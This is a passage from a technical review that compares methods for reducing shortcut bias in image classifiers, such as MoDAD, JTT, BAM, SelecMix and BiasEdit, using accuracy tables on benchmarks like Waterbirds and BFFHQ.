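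*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) builds on this idea with a selection method that needs no group labels. The method first trains a biased network, increasing the weight of the lowest-loss examples after each epoch. It then freezes that network and trains a second one, adding the second network's outputs to the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities so that the second has to learn what the shortcut does not explain. An example's average loss under the biased network measures how badly the shortcut fits it, and its average loss under the second measures how hard its true feature is to learn.

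A clustering step uses the first network's losses to separate the likely exceptions from the rest. The method first keeps as many exceptions as the chosen subset size allows, then fills any remaining places with common examples. For larger subsets, it takes the common examples whose true feature is easiest. For small subsets, it samples across the range of difficulty to preserve variety. The final classifier is an ordinary class-balanced network trained on this subset. The table compares worst-group accuracy for different 10% subsets. MetaShift is another image dataset in which the background is the shortcut.

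| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Group-balanced 10% | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits, ρ = 0.995 | 56.6% | 1.8% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars, background shortcut | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds, 10% of the data is 480 images, enough for all 240 exceptions and an equal number of common images. The selected subset does about as well as one balanced with true group labels, so its gain probably comes from balance. The coloured digits are more informative because exceptions are only 0.5% of the data and can therefore make up at most 5% of a 10% subset. The selected subset still raised worst-group accuracy by 27 points over training on all the data, and it beat the group-balanced subset by 12 points. This suggests that the choice of common examples matters too,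 although the group-balanced result varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 13.8 points).

The improvement came with lower average accuracy on some datasets. It fell from 98.0% to 92.8% on Waterbirds, though it rose from 83.3% to 86.9% on UrbanCars. The method trains two networks on the full dataset before selecting a subset, so it saves computation only if developers reuse the subset. Fazla and Hashemi trained new classifiers on their subsets and did not test whether fine-tuning an already biased network on one would work as well.

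## What augmentation adds to repetition

Upsampling repeats minority images during training but adds no new information about the class. Augmentation alters the copies so that they are harder to memorise. Its value depends on how much of the class's missing variety the altered copies can supply.

### Variety against repetition

Lee and colleagues separated the effects of variety and repetition in an experiment on coloured digits and Corrupted CIFAR-10. They drew bias-conflicting images from a dataset in which these made up either 5% or 1% of the total, and independently set the number of such images in each batch of 256 to either 128 or 2. The table gives accuracy on test sets without the correlation.

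| Bias-conflicting share of the dataset | Bias-conflicting images per batch | Coloured digits | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 128 | 83.8% | 47.0% |
| 5% | 2 | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| 1% | 128 | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| 1% | 2 | 49.9% | 24.0% |

Drawing two images per batch from the larger pool worked better than drawing 128 from the smaller one, by 11 points on the digits and 4 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, even though each image in the smaller pool appeared about 320 times as often. When either pool supplies two exceptions per batch, the shortcut is equally reliable, so the gains of 28 and 13 points from the larger pool must come from variety. Lee and colleagues explain that if the few exceptions include no scribbled digits, for example, the network learns an incomplete idea of the digit's shape.

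Repetition still helped with the larger pool, where raising the number of exceptions per batch from 2 to 128 added 6 points on the digits and 10 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The extra variety came from real images, and five different photographs contain more information than five crops of one. The experiment therefore measures how much variety helps, but not how much variety augmentation can provide.

### Crops, rotations and colour changes

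The simplest augmentation changes an image's framing, orientation or colours at random. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* combines such changes with resampling in a method called PGD. Like MoDAD, PGD continues training the biased network:

1. Train a network with GCE on ordinary batches, transforming the images at random.
2. For each training image, compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the final layer's weights. Set the image's sampling probability in proportion to the length of this gradient.
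3. Continue training the same network with cross-entropy on batches drawn with these probabilities, again with random transformations.

With two classes, the gradient has length √2 (1 − p)‖φ‖, where p is the predicted probability of the correct label and φ is the image's feature vector. If all feature vectors are equally long, the sampler is 95 times as likely to draw an image with p = 0.05 as one with p = 0.99. PGD therefore needs no cut-off between flagged and unflagged images.

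The paper tests GCE and the transformations separately. One of its two datasets, multi-bias MNIST, surrounds each digit with seven shortcuts, including a letter, an item of clothing and several colours.

| Ingredients | Coloured digits, ρ = 0.995 | Multi-bias MNIST, ρ = 0.9 for each shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling only | 84.9% | 40.6% |
| With GCE | 93.2% | 45.7% |
| With transformations | 91.2% | 46.7% |
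| With both | 96.9% | 61.4% |

Adding transformations to GCE cut the errors on coloured digits by more than half and gained almost 16 points on multi-bias MNIST. Some of these gains may come from better sampling probabilities, because PGD also transforms images while training the biased network. The transformations include colour jitter, which directly disturbs a colour shortcut. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't count on choosing a transformation that weakens it.

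PGD transforms all images, but transforming only the exceptions may work better. *A2* (An, Kim and colleagues) compared the options using random crops and rotations. The table gives accuracy on bias-conflicting test images.

| Dataset | No augmentation | Bias-aligned only | Bias-conflicting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ρ = 0.995 | 33.4% | 24.9% | 37.1% | 33.8% |
| Coloured digits, ρ = 0.95 | 83.9% | 82.7% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
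| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.995 | 13.2% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.95 | 27.4% | 27.3% | 28.1% | 27.6% |
| BFFHQ, ρ = 0.995 | 43.9% | 42.2% | 45.7% | 45.1% |

Augmenting only the exceptions gave the best result in every row, but the gain exceeded 2 points only once. The paper describes augmentation as increasing the number of examples, so even these gains may come partly from repetition. Crops and rotations of a few images evidently provide little of the variety that Lee and colleagues found valuable.

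### Mixing examples that contradict the shortcut

Mixup is a standard augmentation that blends two random training examples and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. On BFFHQ, 99% of random pairs consist of two bias-aligned images, so the gender cue and the age label usually blend in the same proportion and the shortcut survives.

*SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) chooses the pairs instead. It matches each image with a partner from the same batch that has either the same label but shortcut features as different as possible, such as a young man for a young woman, or a different label but shortcut features as similar as possible, such as an old woman for a young woman. The method keeps λ at or below one half, so the partner supplies at least half of the blend, and three quarters on average. The blend gets the partner's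 label.

To judge similarity without shortcut labels, SelecMix trains a second network to place images with the same label close together. Its loss adapts GCE to pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs that are already close. The network therefore groups images mainly by the easily learned shortcut.

| Method | Coloured digits, ρ = 0.995 | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.995 | BFFHQ, ρ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
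| ERM | 35.7% | 23.3% | 56.2% |
| ERM with mixup | 36.9% | 23.5% | 52.8% |
| ERM with SelecMix | 70.5% | 38.1% | 71.6% |

Adding ordinary mixup to LfF lowered accuracy in all nine of Hwang and colleagues' test settings. The label given to a mixed example matters as well as the choice of pairs. LISA, an earlier method, uses true shortcut labels to select the same two kinds of pair as SelecMix, but blends the class labels in proportion. It reached 65.2% on BFFHQ, while SelecMix, also using true shortcut labels, reached 75.0%.

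SelecMix also repeats the exceptions, because it often chooses them as partners for blending. Hwang and colleagues don't compare it with drawing the same partners equally often without blending, so their results don't show how much of the gain over ERM comes from repetition and how much from variety.

### Moving the shortcut to other images

Bias-aligned images vary widely in the intended feature. BFFHQ has thousands of images of young women, and a method that could turn them into images of young men would create far more varied minority examples than any number of crops of the few real ones.

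Lee and colleagues augment examples inside the network. One encoder learns the intended features of an image and another learns its shortcut features. After enough training for the encoders to separate the two kinds of feature, the method shuffles the shortcut features among the images in a batch, so the features of a waterbird may be combined with those of a forest. It then trains the main classifier to predict the original label from the combination. Shuffling earlier would produce combinations that are mostly noise.

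BiaSwap (Kim, Lee and Choo, 2021) generates new images. As Pastore and colleagues describe it, BiaSwap uses a GCE-trained network's mistakes and confidence to score how biased each image is, then combines the shortcut attributes of bias-conflicting images with the remaining content of bias-aligned ones. The generator, a Swap Autoencoder, encodes two images and exchanges parts of their codes. In their comparison, BiaSwap beats ERM on Corrupted CIFAR-10 by 7.7 points at ρ = 0.995 but by only 1.7 at ρ = 0.95, where there are more real bias-conflicting images. Its accuracy on bias-conflicting images in BFFHQ is 58.9%, slightly below their ERM result of 60.1%, although the two figures may come from different training setups.

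The *A2* method trains an image generator on the biased dataset, adapts it to the training images with the highest loss, and uses it to translate bias-aligned images into bias-conflicting ones. On coloured digits with ρ = 0.995, adding the translated images raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 33.4% to 67.5%, while adding crops and rotations of the real bias-conflicting images raised it only to 37.1%. The translated set is also much larger, so the difference reflects both the number and the variety of the new images.

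### BiasEdit and training sets without exceptions

*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses pretrained models to find the shortcut and edit it. A vision-language model first lists keywords for each image, such as "woman", "dress" or "glasses". For each class, the method takes the keywords that make the class more likely, excludes those that name the class, and picks the one with the highest mutual information with the class. Mutual information measures how much a keyword reduces uncertainty about the label. If half the faces are young, and all of the young people but none of the old ones are women, "woman" removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty. A keyword that appears on 1% of faces, all of them young, removes only about 0.01 bits. In BFFHQ, the method picked "woman" as the shortcut for young people with this criterion and "snacks" without it.

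A text-guided editing model then makes two new versions of every image. One changes the shortcut (here, gender) and keeps the label (age), so a young woman becomes a young man. The other keeps the shortcut and changes the label, so she becomes an old woman, labeled "old". A new classifier trains on the originals and both sets of edits.

This augmentation works even if the training set has no exceptions to the shortcut, so there are no minority examples to upsample. Seo and colleagues tested it on four such datasets, including Dogs & Cats, where the shortcut is the brightness of the fur. They trained the image networks from random weights and chose the final version of each using validation images in which the shortcut also matched the label perfectly.

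| Dataset | ERM, conflicting | ERM, aligned | BiasEdit, conflicting | BiasEdit, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.6% | 100.0% | 91.3% | 96.6% |
| BFFHQ | 38.0% | 99.3% | 62.5% | 98.9% |
| Dogs & Cats | 20.0% | 97.3% | 59.0% | 96.9% |
| Waterbirds | 21.7% | 95.1% | 58.3% | 91.5% |

BiasEdit raised accuracy on conflicting images by between 25 and 91 points, but on the three photographic datasets it left a gap of more than 30 points between accuracy on aligned and conflicting images. The size of the training set explains little of the gain. When Seo and colleagues cut the edited dataset back to the original size, the mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points on three datasets and by 5 on Dogs & Cats. The quality of the new images mattered more. On BFFHQ, the same mean was 68.6% for ERM and 80.7% with edited images, but 62.0% with images that a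 text-to-image model generated from captions. The generated faces often differed from the originals in pose and camera angle, which captions describe poorly.

Seo and colleagues also ran SelecMix on these datasets. The version they selected for the highest accuracy on bias-conflicting images scored 83.7% on those images in Waterbirds but only 27.9% on bias-aligned ones. A network that scores so far below chance on aligned images has probably learned the reverse of the shortcut, yet it would look like the better method if judged by conflicting accuracy alone.

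If every young person in the data is a woman, the images and labels alone can't establish whether "young" refers to age or gender. BiasEdit resolves this with outside information from the class name and from pretrained models that have already learned what a young man looks like. However, it picks the most informative keyword in each class even when that keyword isn't a shortcut. For old people, the keyword could be grey hair, which is a legitimate sign of age. The gain was also smaller on less tidy data. On web photographs of doctors and nurses, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 53.1% on bias-conflicting examples but fell from 92.4% to 88.3% on bias-aligned ones.

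### Augmentation and reweighting tested separately

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) contains the comparison closest to MoDAD's setting. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts people can understand, such as "beach" or "hooked beak", and then predicts the label from those scores. A person marks the concepts that are shortcuts, and the method uses the model's scores for these concepts in place of shortcut labels.

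The method weights each image so that the marked concepts become independent of the label. With perfect background scores on Waterbirds, a waterbird on land would get a weight of 14.7 and a waterbird on water would get 0.27. The augmentation mainly alters images with low weights, which are likely to be bias-aligned. For example, it might paste a patch of bamboo onto a waterbird on water and keep the label "waterbird". *A2* found that augmenting bias-aligned images does harm, but it used crops and rotations, which leave the shortcut in place, while the pasted patches conflict with it.

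Enouen and Galhotra started from trained, biased models of two types. They fine-tuned all of PIP-Net, whose concepts are image patches, but only the final linear layer of Post-hoc CBM, whose concepts are words. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training after the concepts were removed | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
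| Ordinary | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Reweighting only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Augmentation only | 75.5% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 86.3% |
| Both | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Adding augmentation to reweighting gained 5.2, 1.2 and 2.0 points in three cases and lost 3.7 in the fourth. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 5 points for PIP-Net on Waterbirds and about 15 for Post-hoc CBM. The evidence suggests that augmentation has a modest but unreliable benefit when the whole network can change.

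### MoDAD's three copies

MoDAD adds three augmented copies of every flagged image in a batch, which creates its 4:1 ratio. Pastore and colleagues list the image transformations for each dataset in their appendix:

| Dataset | Listed transformations | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Random 32 × 32 crop, padding, random flip | Crop and flip |
| BAR | Random resized crop, random flip, standardised colours | Crop and flip |
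| BFFHQ | Resizing, padding, standardised colours | None |
| Waterbirds | Resizing, standardised colours | None |

If the list is complete, the three copies of a BFFHQ or Waterbirds image are identical to the original. Because all four are in the same batch, adding the copies is almost exactly like multiplying the image's loss by four. The copies would add no variety or protection against memorising, and MoDAD's gains on these two datasets would come only from repetition and continued training.

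On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the copies may also vary less than the list suggests. The images are 32 × 32 pixels, so a 32 × 32 crop changes them only if they are padded first, as is usual. The appendix lists the crop first. If the crop was applied in that order, each copy is either identical to the original or its mirror image. BAR is the only dataset whose copies clearly differ in framing.

The appendix presents these as general preprocessing steps, so the three copies may receive further changes that it doesn't mention. The README for Pastore and colleagues' code doesn't describe any, but it refers to experiment_utils.py for the available operations, so that file is the place to check exactly how the copies are treated.

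None of the reported ablations isolates augmentation. Pastore and colleagues vary the detector, its cut-off and the network they fine-tune, but always keep the three copies. A direct test would hold the 4:1 ratio fixed and compare identical copies with augmented ones. A second run without copies would show whether the higher ratio helps.

### When altered copies mislead

An altered copy is useful only if its label is still right. A digit 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, and colour jitter can turn blond hair brown, which would make the label wrong in CelebA. A tight crop of a Waterbirds image can leave only the background. If the image showed a waterbird on land, training on the crop teaches the network to predict "waterbird" from land. SelecMix has a similar problem when it blends a waterbird and a landbird almost equally but labels the result as only one of them.

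Other transformations preserve the label but leave the shortcut intact. A mirrored photograph of a young woman still shows a young woman, so it gives the network another example that fits the shortcut. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, colour jitter could make brightness, contrast and saturation, three of the ten corruptions, harder to tell apart, but it would not affect pixelation.

Edited images carry a further risk because the editor may leave subtle traces. In BiasEdit's tests without real exceptions, every bias-conflicting training image is edited, so a network could learn to ignore gender only when those traces are present and still rely on it for real photographs. That could account for part of the remaining gap on BFFHQ. Seo and colleagues had 22 people rate 80 edited web images, and the average score for naturalness was 4.3 out of 5. But a network can pick up traces that people don't notice,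 so a better test would be to train a classifier to distinguish edited images from originals.

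## Fine-tuning and retraining compared on the same benchmarks

Pastore and colleagues report higher accuracy for MoDAD than for JTT on all four datasets they tested. But the methods differ in how they find the exceptions, how strongly they emphasise them, which weights they start from and when they stop training. The overall scores therefore can't show whether fine-tuning a biased network works better than training a new one. Experiments that change one factor at a time are more informative, and their results are mixed.

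### MoDAD's results against JTT

The table gives test accuracies. "JTT's flags" means that MoDAD's fine-tuning step used the examples that JTT's identification model had misclassified.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | JTT | Fine-tuning, JTT's flags | MoDAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.95 | Average | 39.88% | 41.20% | not tested | 50.48% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.98 | Average | 30.37% | 31.44% | not tested | 41.27% |
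| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.995 | Average | 21.43% | 23.66% | not tested | 27.26% |
| BAR | Average | 58.00% | 68.53% | 63.25% | 69.83% |
| BFFHQ | Conflicting | 60.13% | 62.20% | 61.13% | 68.33% |
| Waterbirds | Conflicting (but see below) | 84.31% | 86.00% | 87.93% | 89.43% |

MoDAD's 1.3-point lead over JTT on BAR could be noise, since JTT's result has a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Its 6.1-point lead on BFFHQ is more convincing, but it scores about 1 point lower than JTT on the bias-aligned half of that test set (98.7% against 99.7%, inferred from the averages).

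MoDAD's largest leads over JTT are on Corrupted CIFAR-10, but they are weak evidence for fine-tuning because JTT barely improves on ERM there. LfF and the feature-shuffling method of Lee and colleagues also don't fine-tune an ERM network, but they score 50.72% and 51.13% at ρ = 0.95, and both beat MoDAD at ρ = 0.995. Poor tuning may explain JTT's low scores. The validation set of Corrupted CIFAR-10 has the same correlation level as the training set, so choosing settings by average validation accuracy would favor models that rely on the shortcut. Pastore and colleagues don't say how JTT was tuned.

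On BAR and BFFHQ, fine-tuning with JTT's flags did worse than JTT, so fine-tuning alone does not explain MoDAD's advantage. Replacing JTT's flags with MoDAD's added 6.6 points on BAR and 7.2 on BFFHQ, more than MoDAD's entire lead over JTT on each dataset. How the detector is fitted also matters. When Pastore and colleagues fitted one outlier detector to all classes instead of one per class, fine-tuning reached only 61.16% on BAR and 59.70% on BFFHQ, slightly below ERM on the latter.

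These results don't establish that retraining is the better second stage, because the flags and the listed JTT scores may come from different JTT runs. Retraining on MoDAD's flags would settle the question, but that result is missing for both datasets. Pastore apparently tested this combination only on Waterbirds, where better flags made little difference.

### The Waterbirds figures mix two measures

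Pastore and colleagues label their Waterbirds results as conflicting accuracy, but several of the figures they give for other methods are identical to worst-group accuracies in other papers. These include 91.4% for group DRO, as well as 78.7% for EIIL and 76.2% for GEORGE, two methods that infer groups from the data. Li and colleagues list the EIIL and GEORGE figures as worst-group accuracies. JTT's 86.0% is also close to its published worst-group accuracy of 86.7%.

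Worst-group accuracy and conflicting accuracy can differ considerably on Waterbirds because the test set has 2,255 landbirds on water but only 642 waterbirds on land, so landbirds make up 78% of the images used to compute conflicting accuracy. JTT's conflicting accuracy must be at least its worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, so MoDAD leads by at most 2.7 points. If JTT classified 86.7% of the waterbirds on land and 90% of the landbirds on water correctly, its conflicting accuracy would be 89.3%, almost the same as MoDAD's. MoDAD's worst-group accuracy could be well below 89.4%, since 92% on landbirds on water and 80% on waterbirds on land would also give a conflicting accuracy of about 89.4%.

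The ERM baselines also differ. Liu and colleagues' network has a conflicting accuracy of 73.1%, calculated from its group accuracies, compared with 84.3% for the network that MoDAD starts from. MoDAD improves on its own baseline by 5.1 points, and part of its high final score comes from that better start. The fairest Waterbirds comparison in the paper is between the two sets of flags, since both runs use the same fine-tuning step and presumably the same measure. MoDAD's flags gave 89.43% and JTT's gave 87.93%, a difference smaller than MoDAD's standard deviation of 1.69 points.

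### Fine-tuning for 100 updates on a small selected set

Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, also fine-tune a biased network, but far more briefly than MoDAD. They select examples by self-influence, which estimates how much an example's own loss would rise if training had left it out:

I(z) = gᵀ H⁻¹ g,

where g is the gradient of the example's loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. For a network with a single weight, this is g²/H, so an example with a gradient nine times as large has 81 times the self-influence. A network can usually classify a waterbird on water correctly without having trained on that particular image, because many others resemble it. A waterbird on land has much less support from the rest of the training set.

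Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network with GCE for five epochs, so that it learns the shortcut but little else.
2. Compute every training image's self-influence using the final layer only, and select the 100 highest-scoring images in each class.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with two other random initialisations and keep only the images selected all three times. These form the selected set P.
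4. Reset the final layer of the biased network to be repaired, then update all its layers 100 times with the loss L = CE(P) + 0.1 × CE(R), where CE is the average cross-entropy and R is a fresh random sample of the other training images, equal in size to P.

The selected set has a weight of 1 and the random sample a weight of 0.1, so the selected images supply 91% of the total weight. About two thirds of the selected images are bias-conflicting on BFFHQ and Waterbirds, which gives bias-conflicting images about 60% of the weight, or a ratio of 1.5:1 to bias-aligned images. This matches the earlier estimate for MoDAD on BFFHQ once detection errors are included. But each selected image appears only 100 times, whereas MoDAD on BFFHQ could process a single image 20,000 times.

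On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the two methods reached almost the same accuracy from almost the same baselines:

| Correlation level | ERM before MoDAD | MoDAD | ERM before self-influence method | After self-influence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.95 | 39.88% | 50.48% | 40.24% | 49.30% |
| ρ = 0.98 | 30.37% | 41.27% | 28.99% | 40.75% |
| ρ = 0.995 | 21.43% | 27.26% | 20.50% | 26.61% |

The agreement suggests that neither MoDAD's outlier detector nor its long fine-tuning run is essential on this dataset. The methods also differ less than their numbers of updates suggest. With one draw per training image, MoDAD makes about 17,600 updates at a learning rate of 0.00001, while Jung and colleagues make 100 at a rate that starts at 0.001 and decays. Both use a form of the Adam optimiser, which limits how far each update moves a weight to about the learning rate. A weight could therefore move by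 about 0.18 in MoDAD, if its learning rate stays constant, which is three or four times the roughly 0.05 possible in the shorter method.

### The same fine-tuning from different starting networks

Jung and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to networks that other methods had already debiased. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after fine-tuning. The Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracies, and the SelecMix networks also use LfF.

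| Starting network | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.995 | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.95 | BFFHQ, conflicting | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.5% → 26.6% | 40.2% → 49.3% | 53.5% → 56.0% | 68.7% → 87.6% |
| LfF | 25.3% → 27.6% | 46.2% → 52.0% | 55.3% → 57.1% | 75.3% → 87.9% |
| Feature shuffling | 27.1% → 25.7% | 45.0% → 52.6% | 52.1% → 56.6% | 77.6% → 87.1% |
| SelecMix | 37.6% → 38.7% | 54.9% → 59.7% | 63.1% → 65.8% | 74.7% → 89.7% |

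Fine-tuning improved the network in 15 of these 16 cases, so it can be used after other debiasing methods as well as in place of them. The starting network made little difference on Waterbirds, where accuracies differed by 9 points before fine-tuning and by less than 3 afterwards. It mattered much more on Corrupted CIFAR-10. At ρ = 0.995, the SelecMix network was 17 points ahead of the ERM network before fine-tuning and still 12 points ahead afterwards.

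Fine-tuning can also start from a network trained with JTT. It raised JTT's worst-group accuracy from 70.2% to 73.6% on MultiNLI and from 63.7% to 78.5% on CivilComments, but average accuracy on CivilComments fell from 92.6% to 86.9%. Much of the CivilComments gain probably comes from a weak baseline, since Li and colleagues reran JTT's published code on the same dataset and obtained 77.7% without any further step. Class balancing may also contribute, because the selection rule takes the same number of candidates from each class, and balancing alone is known to help greatly on CivilComments.

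Fine-tuning had a clearer advantage when there was no shortcut. On a version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 in which the corruption was unrelated to the label, ERM scored 76.0%. Fine-tuning the ERM network lowered this to 73.6%, about as much as the 2.1 points MoDAD lost on the original CIFAR-10. LfF, feature shuffling and SelecMix, which debias throughout training, scored between 63.4% and 66.6%. A network that has already learned the task seems to lose less from unnecessary debiasing. Selecting 2,000 candidates per class instead of 100 removed the loss. However, a set that large would contain mostly bias-aligned images when exceptions are rare, and a developer doesn't know in advance which case applies.

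### BAM's second stage

The most direct comparison of fine-tuning and retraining is between BAM and JTT. BAM, the method of Li and colleagues, gives every training example its own learnable variable. Its second stage minimises the same loss as JTT's final model, with each error-set example repeated μ times, but it continues from the weights of the first-stage network instead of starting again.

On Waterbirds, the best settings were T = 20 epochs for the first stage and μ = 140, with 360 epochs of training in total. Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.1% at μ = 20 to 85.6% at μ = 50, then stayed between 88.4% and 90.1% for all tested values from 70 to 180.

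Li and colleagues compared BAM with their own JTT runs. They chose settings and stopping points either by worst-group validation accuracy or by the smallest difference in validation accuracy between classes. The second criterion requires no group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracies.

| Dataset | JTT, group labels | BAM, group labels | JTT, class difference | BAM, class difference |
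|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.8% | 89.2% | 87.1% | 89.1% |
| CelebA | 78.7% | 83.5% | 75.4% | 80.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 71.2% | 66.5% | 70.8% |
| CivilComments | 77.7% | 79.3% | 77.7% | 79.3% |

BAM did better in every comparison, though its lead on CivilComments was smaller than its standard deviation of 2.7 points. The methods differed in both their error sets and their starting weights in these runs. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues trained a second version of BAM on Waterbirds that used the same error sets but started stage two with a separate network. They tried eleven first-stage lengths from 10 to 120 epochs, tuned μ for each version, and averaged three runs. Continuing to train the first network gave higher worst-group accuracy at every first-stage length.

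Because the error sets are identical, better identification can't explain the result. Extra training probably doesn't explain it either, at least for the shortest first stages, where it is 10 epochs in a schedule of 360. Li and colleagues conclude that what the network learns in the biased stage helps the final classifier.

However, the benefit may depend on how the first network was trained. With the variables switched off, BAM is essentially JTT that keeps training the first network instead of starting a new one. Its best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was then 87.1%, while Li and colleagues' ordinary JTT runs reached 86.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The two figures come from different searches over settings, but they show no clear gain from continuing to train a plain ERM network.

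### Why a biased start helped BAM but hurt MoDAD

Pastore and colleagues obtained a result that seems to contradict BAM's. They ran MoDAD's fine-tuning step on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.95 from two starting points:

| Starting network | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ERM network | 50.48% |
| Deliberately biased GCE network | 38.35% |

Fine-tuning the GCE network gave a worse classifier than ERM without debiasing (39.88%). Pastore and colleagues attribute this to the network's extreme bias, which makes it harder to correct.

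Li and colleagues compared a biased network with one that had not trained on the biased data, while Pastore and colleagues compared two networks that had both trained on biased data. Starting from a biased network could work better than starting from a fresh one, but less well as the bias becomes stronger. Neither paper tests all three starting points on the same dataset.

Pretraining is another likely reason. BAM's Waterbirds network starts from ImageNet weights, so it has useful features for recognising birds before it learns the shortcut. Pastore and colleagues used ImageNet weights only for the photographic datasets, so their CIFAR-10 network had to learn what a cat or a truck looks like from the biased images, and GCE weakens the influence of the images that contradict the shortcut. Jung and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the starting network made much more difference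 on Corrupted CIFAR-10 than on Waterbirds.

BAM's second stage can also change the weights more than MoDAD's. BAM uses the same learning rate in both stages, and with the best settings its second stage is about 17 times as long as the first. MoDAD trains its GCE network on Corrupted CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs at a rate of 0.001, then fine-tunes it for 100 epochs at a hundredth of that rate. The lower rate may be enough to correct an ERM network but not the GCE network, which is much more biased. Repeating the GCE run at a higher fine-tuning rate would test this.

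The results support MoDAD's use of a GCE network for identification and a separate ERM network for fine-tuning, at least when training starts from random weights. BAM shows that a single pretrained network can be used for both.

### Labels used for tuning and stopping

Tuning for average instead of worst-group validation accuracy lowers JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.7% to 62.5%. According to Liu and colleagues, tuning for average accuracy generally leads to longer training and weaker penalties on large weights, both of which make memorising easier. LfF's worst-group accuracy drops even more, from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA.

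This weakness comes more from the selection rule than from retraining. When Li and colleagues used the class-difference rule, JTT reached 87.1% on Waterbirds without group labels. But their search still used some label information indirectly, because they stayed close to the learning rates, penalties and other settings that Liu and colleagues had found using group labels.

The class-difference rule can miss a classifier that is equally biased in both classes. For example, Liu and colleagues' ERM network is strongly biased, but it correctly classifies about 84.5% of waterbirds and 86.3% of landbirds on the Waterbirds test set. The difference is less than 2 points, so the network would look nearly ideal under the rule. In BAM and JTT, the rule worked for choosing among networks trained on a heavily repeated error set, but it should not be used as a general test for bias.

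A small number of group labels may be enough. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both reduced the labelled validation set for Waterbirds, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Share of the validation set | JTT | BAM |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.7% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 89.1% |
| 10% | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 86.2% |

With only 5% of the validation set, about 60 images remain, including a handful from the smallest group, so worst-group accuracy is a very noisy basis for choosing settings. BAM is less affected, perhaps because its results vary less with the settings. But BAM reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy when tuned with the class-difference rule on the full validation set, more than when tuned with group labels on 10% of it.

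MoDAD avoids the selection problem by fixing the number of epochs in advance. Jung and colleagues also use fixed settings, with 100 updates and 100 candidates per class on every dataset, and evaluate the final network. A developer can apply fixed settings without group labels, but the test is fair only if the researchers also chose those settings without looking at group results. Pastore and colleagues don't explain their choice of settings for MoDAD, and the length of the identification run varies from 30 to 100 epochs between datasets. MoDAD's results on BFFHQ and Waterbirds are still better evidence of how a method performs without group labels than JTT's published figures, which rely on tuning with those labels.

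### Recent results with equal access to labels

Wang and colleagues, who introduced ProME in August 2026, sort published worst-group accuracies by the group labels each method uses. Their list doesn't include MoDAD or BAM. Of the methods listed, CnC trains a new network to give images of the same class similar features even when their shortcuts differ. XRM infers groups and then trains with group DRO. DFR and AFR (Qiu and colleagues) both freeze a trained network and fit a new final layer.

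| Method | Use of validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| JTT | Choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| CnC | Choosing settings | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% |
| AFR | Choosing settings | 90.4% | 82.0% | 68.7% |
| DFR | Fitting the final layer and choosing settings | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| ProME | Fitting the final layer and choosing settings | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |

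Among the methods that use validation labels only to choose settings, neither keeping the ERM network nor training a new one is consistently better. AFR, which keeps it, does best on Waterbirds, but CnC, which trains a new one, leads by almost 7 points on CelebA. On CivilComments, all three methods in this group are within a point of each other. More labels don't guarantee better results, since XRM uses none and still beats DFR on two of the three datasets. The figures come from each paper's own setup, so small differences mean little.

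One method's lead over another may also disappear if the developer later fits a new final layer. Wang and colleagues trained four variants of their method on Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2%. After they fitted a new final layer to each variant with group-labelled validation data, the range was 90.3% to 91.6%. Anyone comparing fine-tuning with retraining should therefore state whether a new final layer will be fitted afterwards.

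### Training runs and computing time

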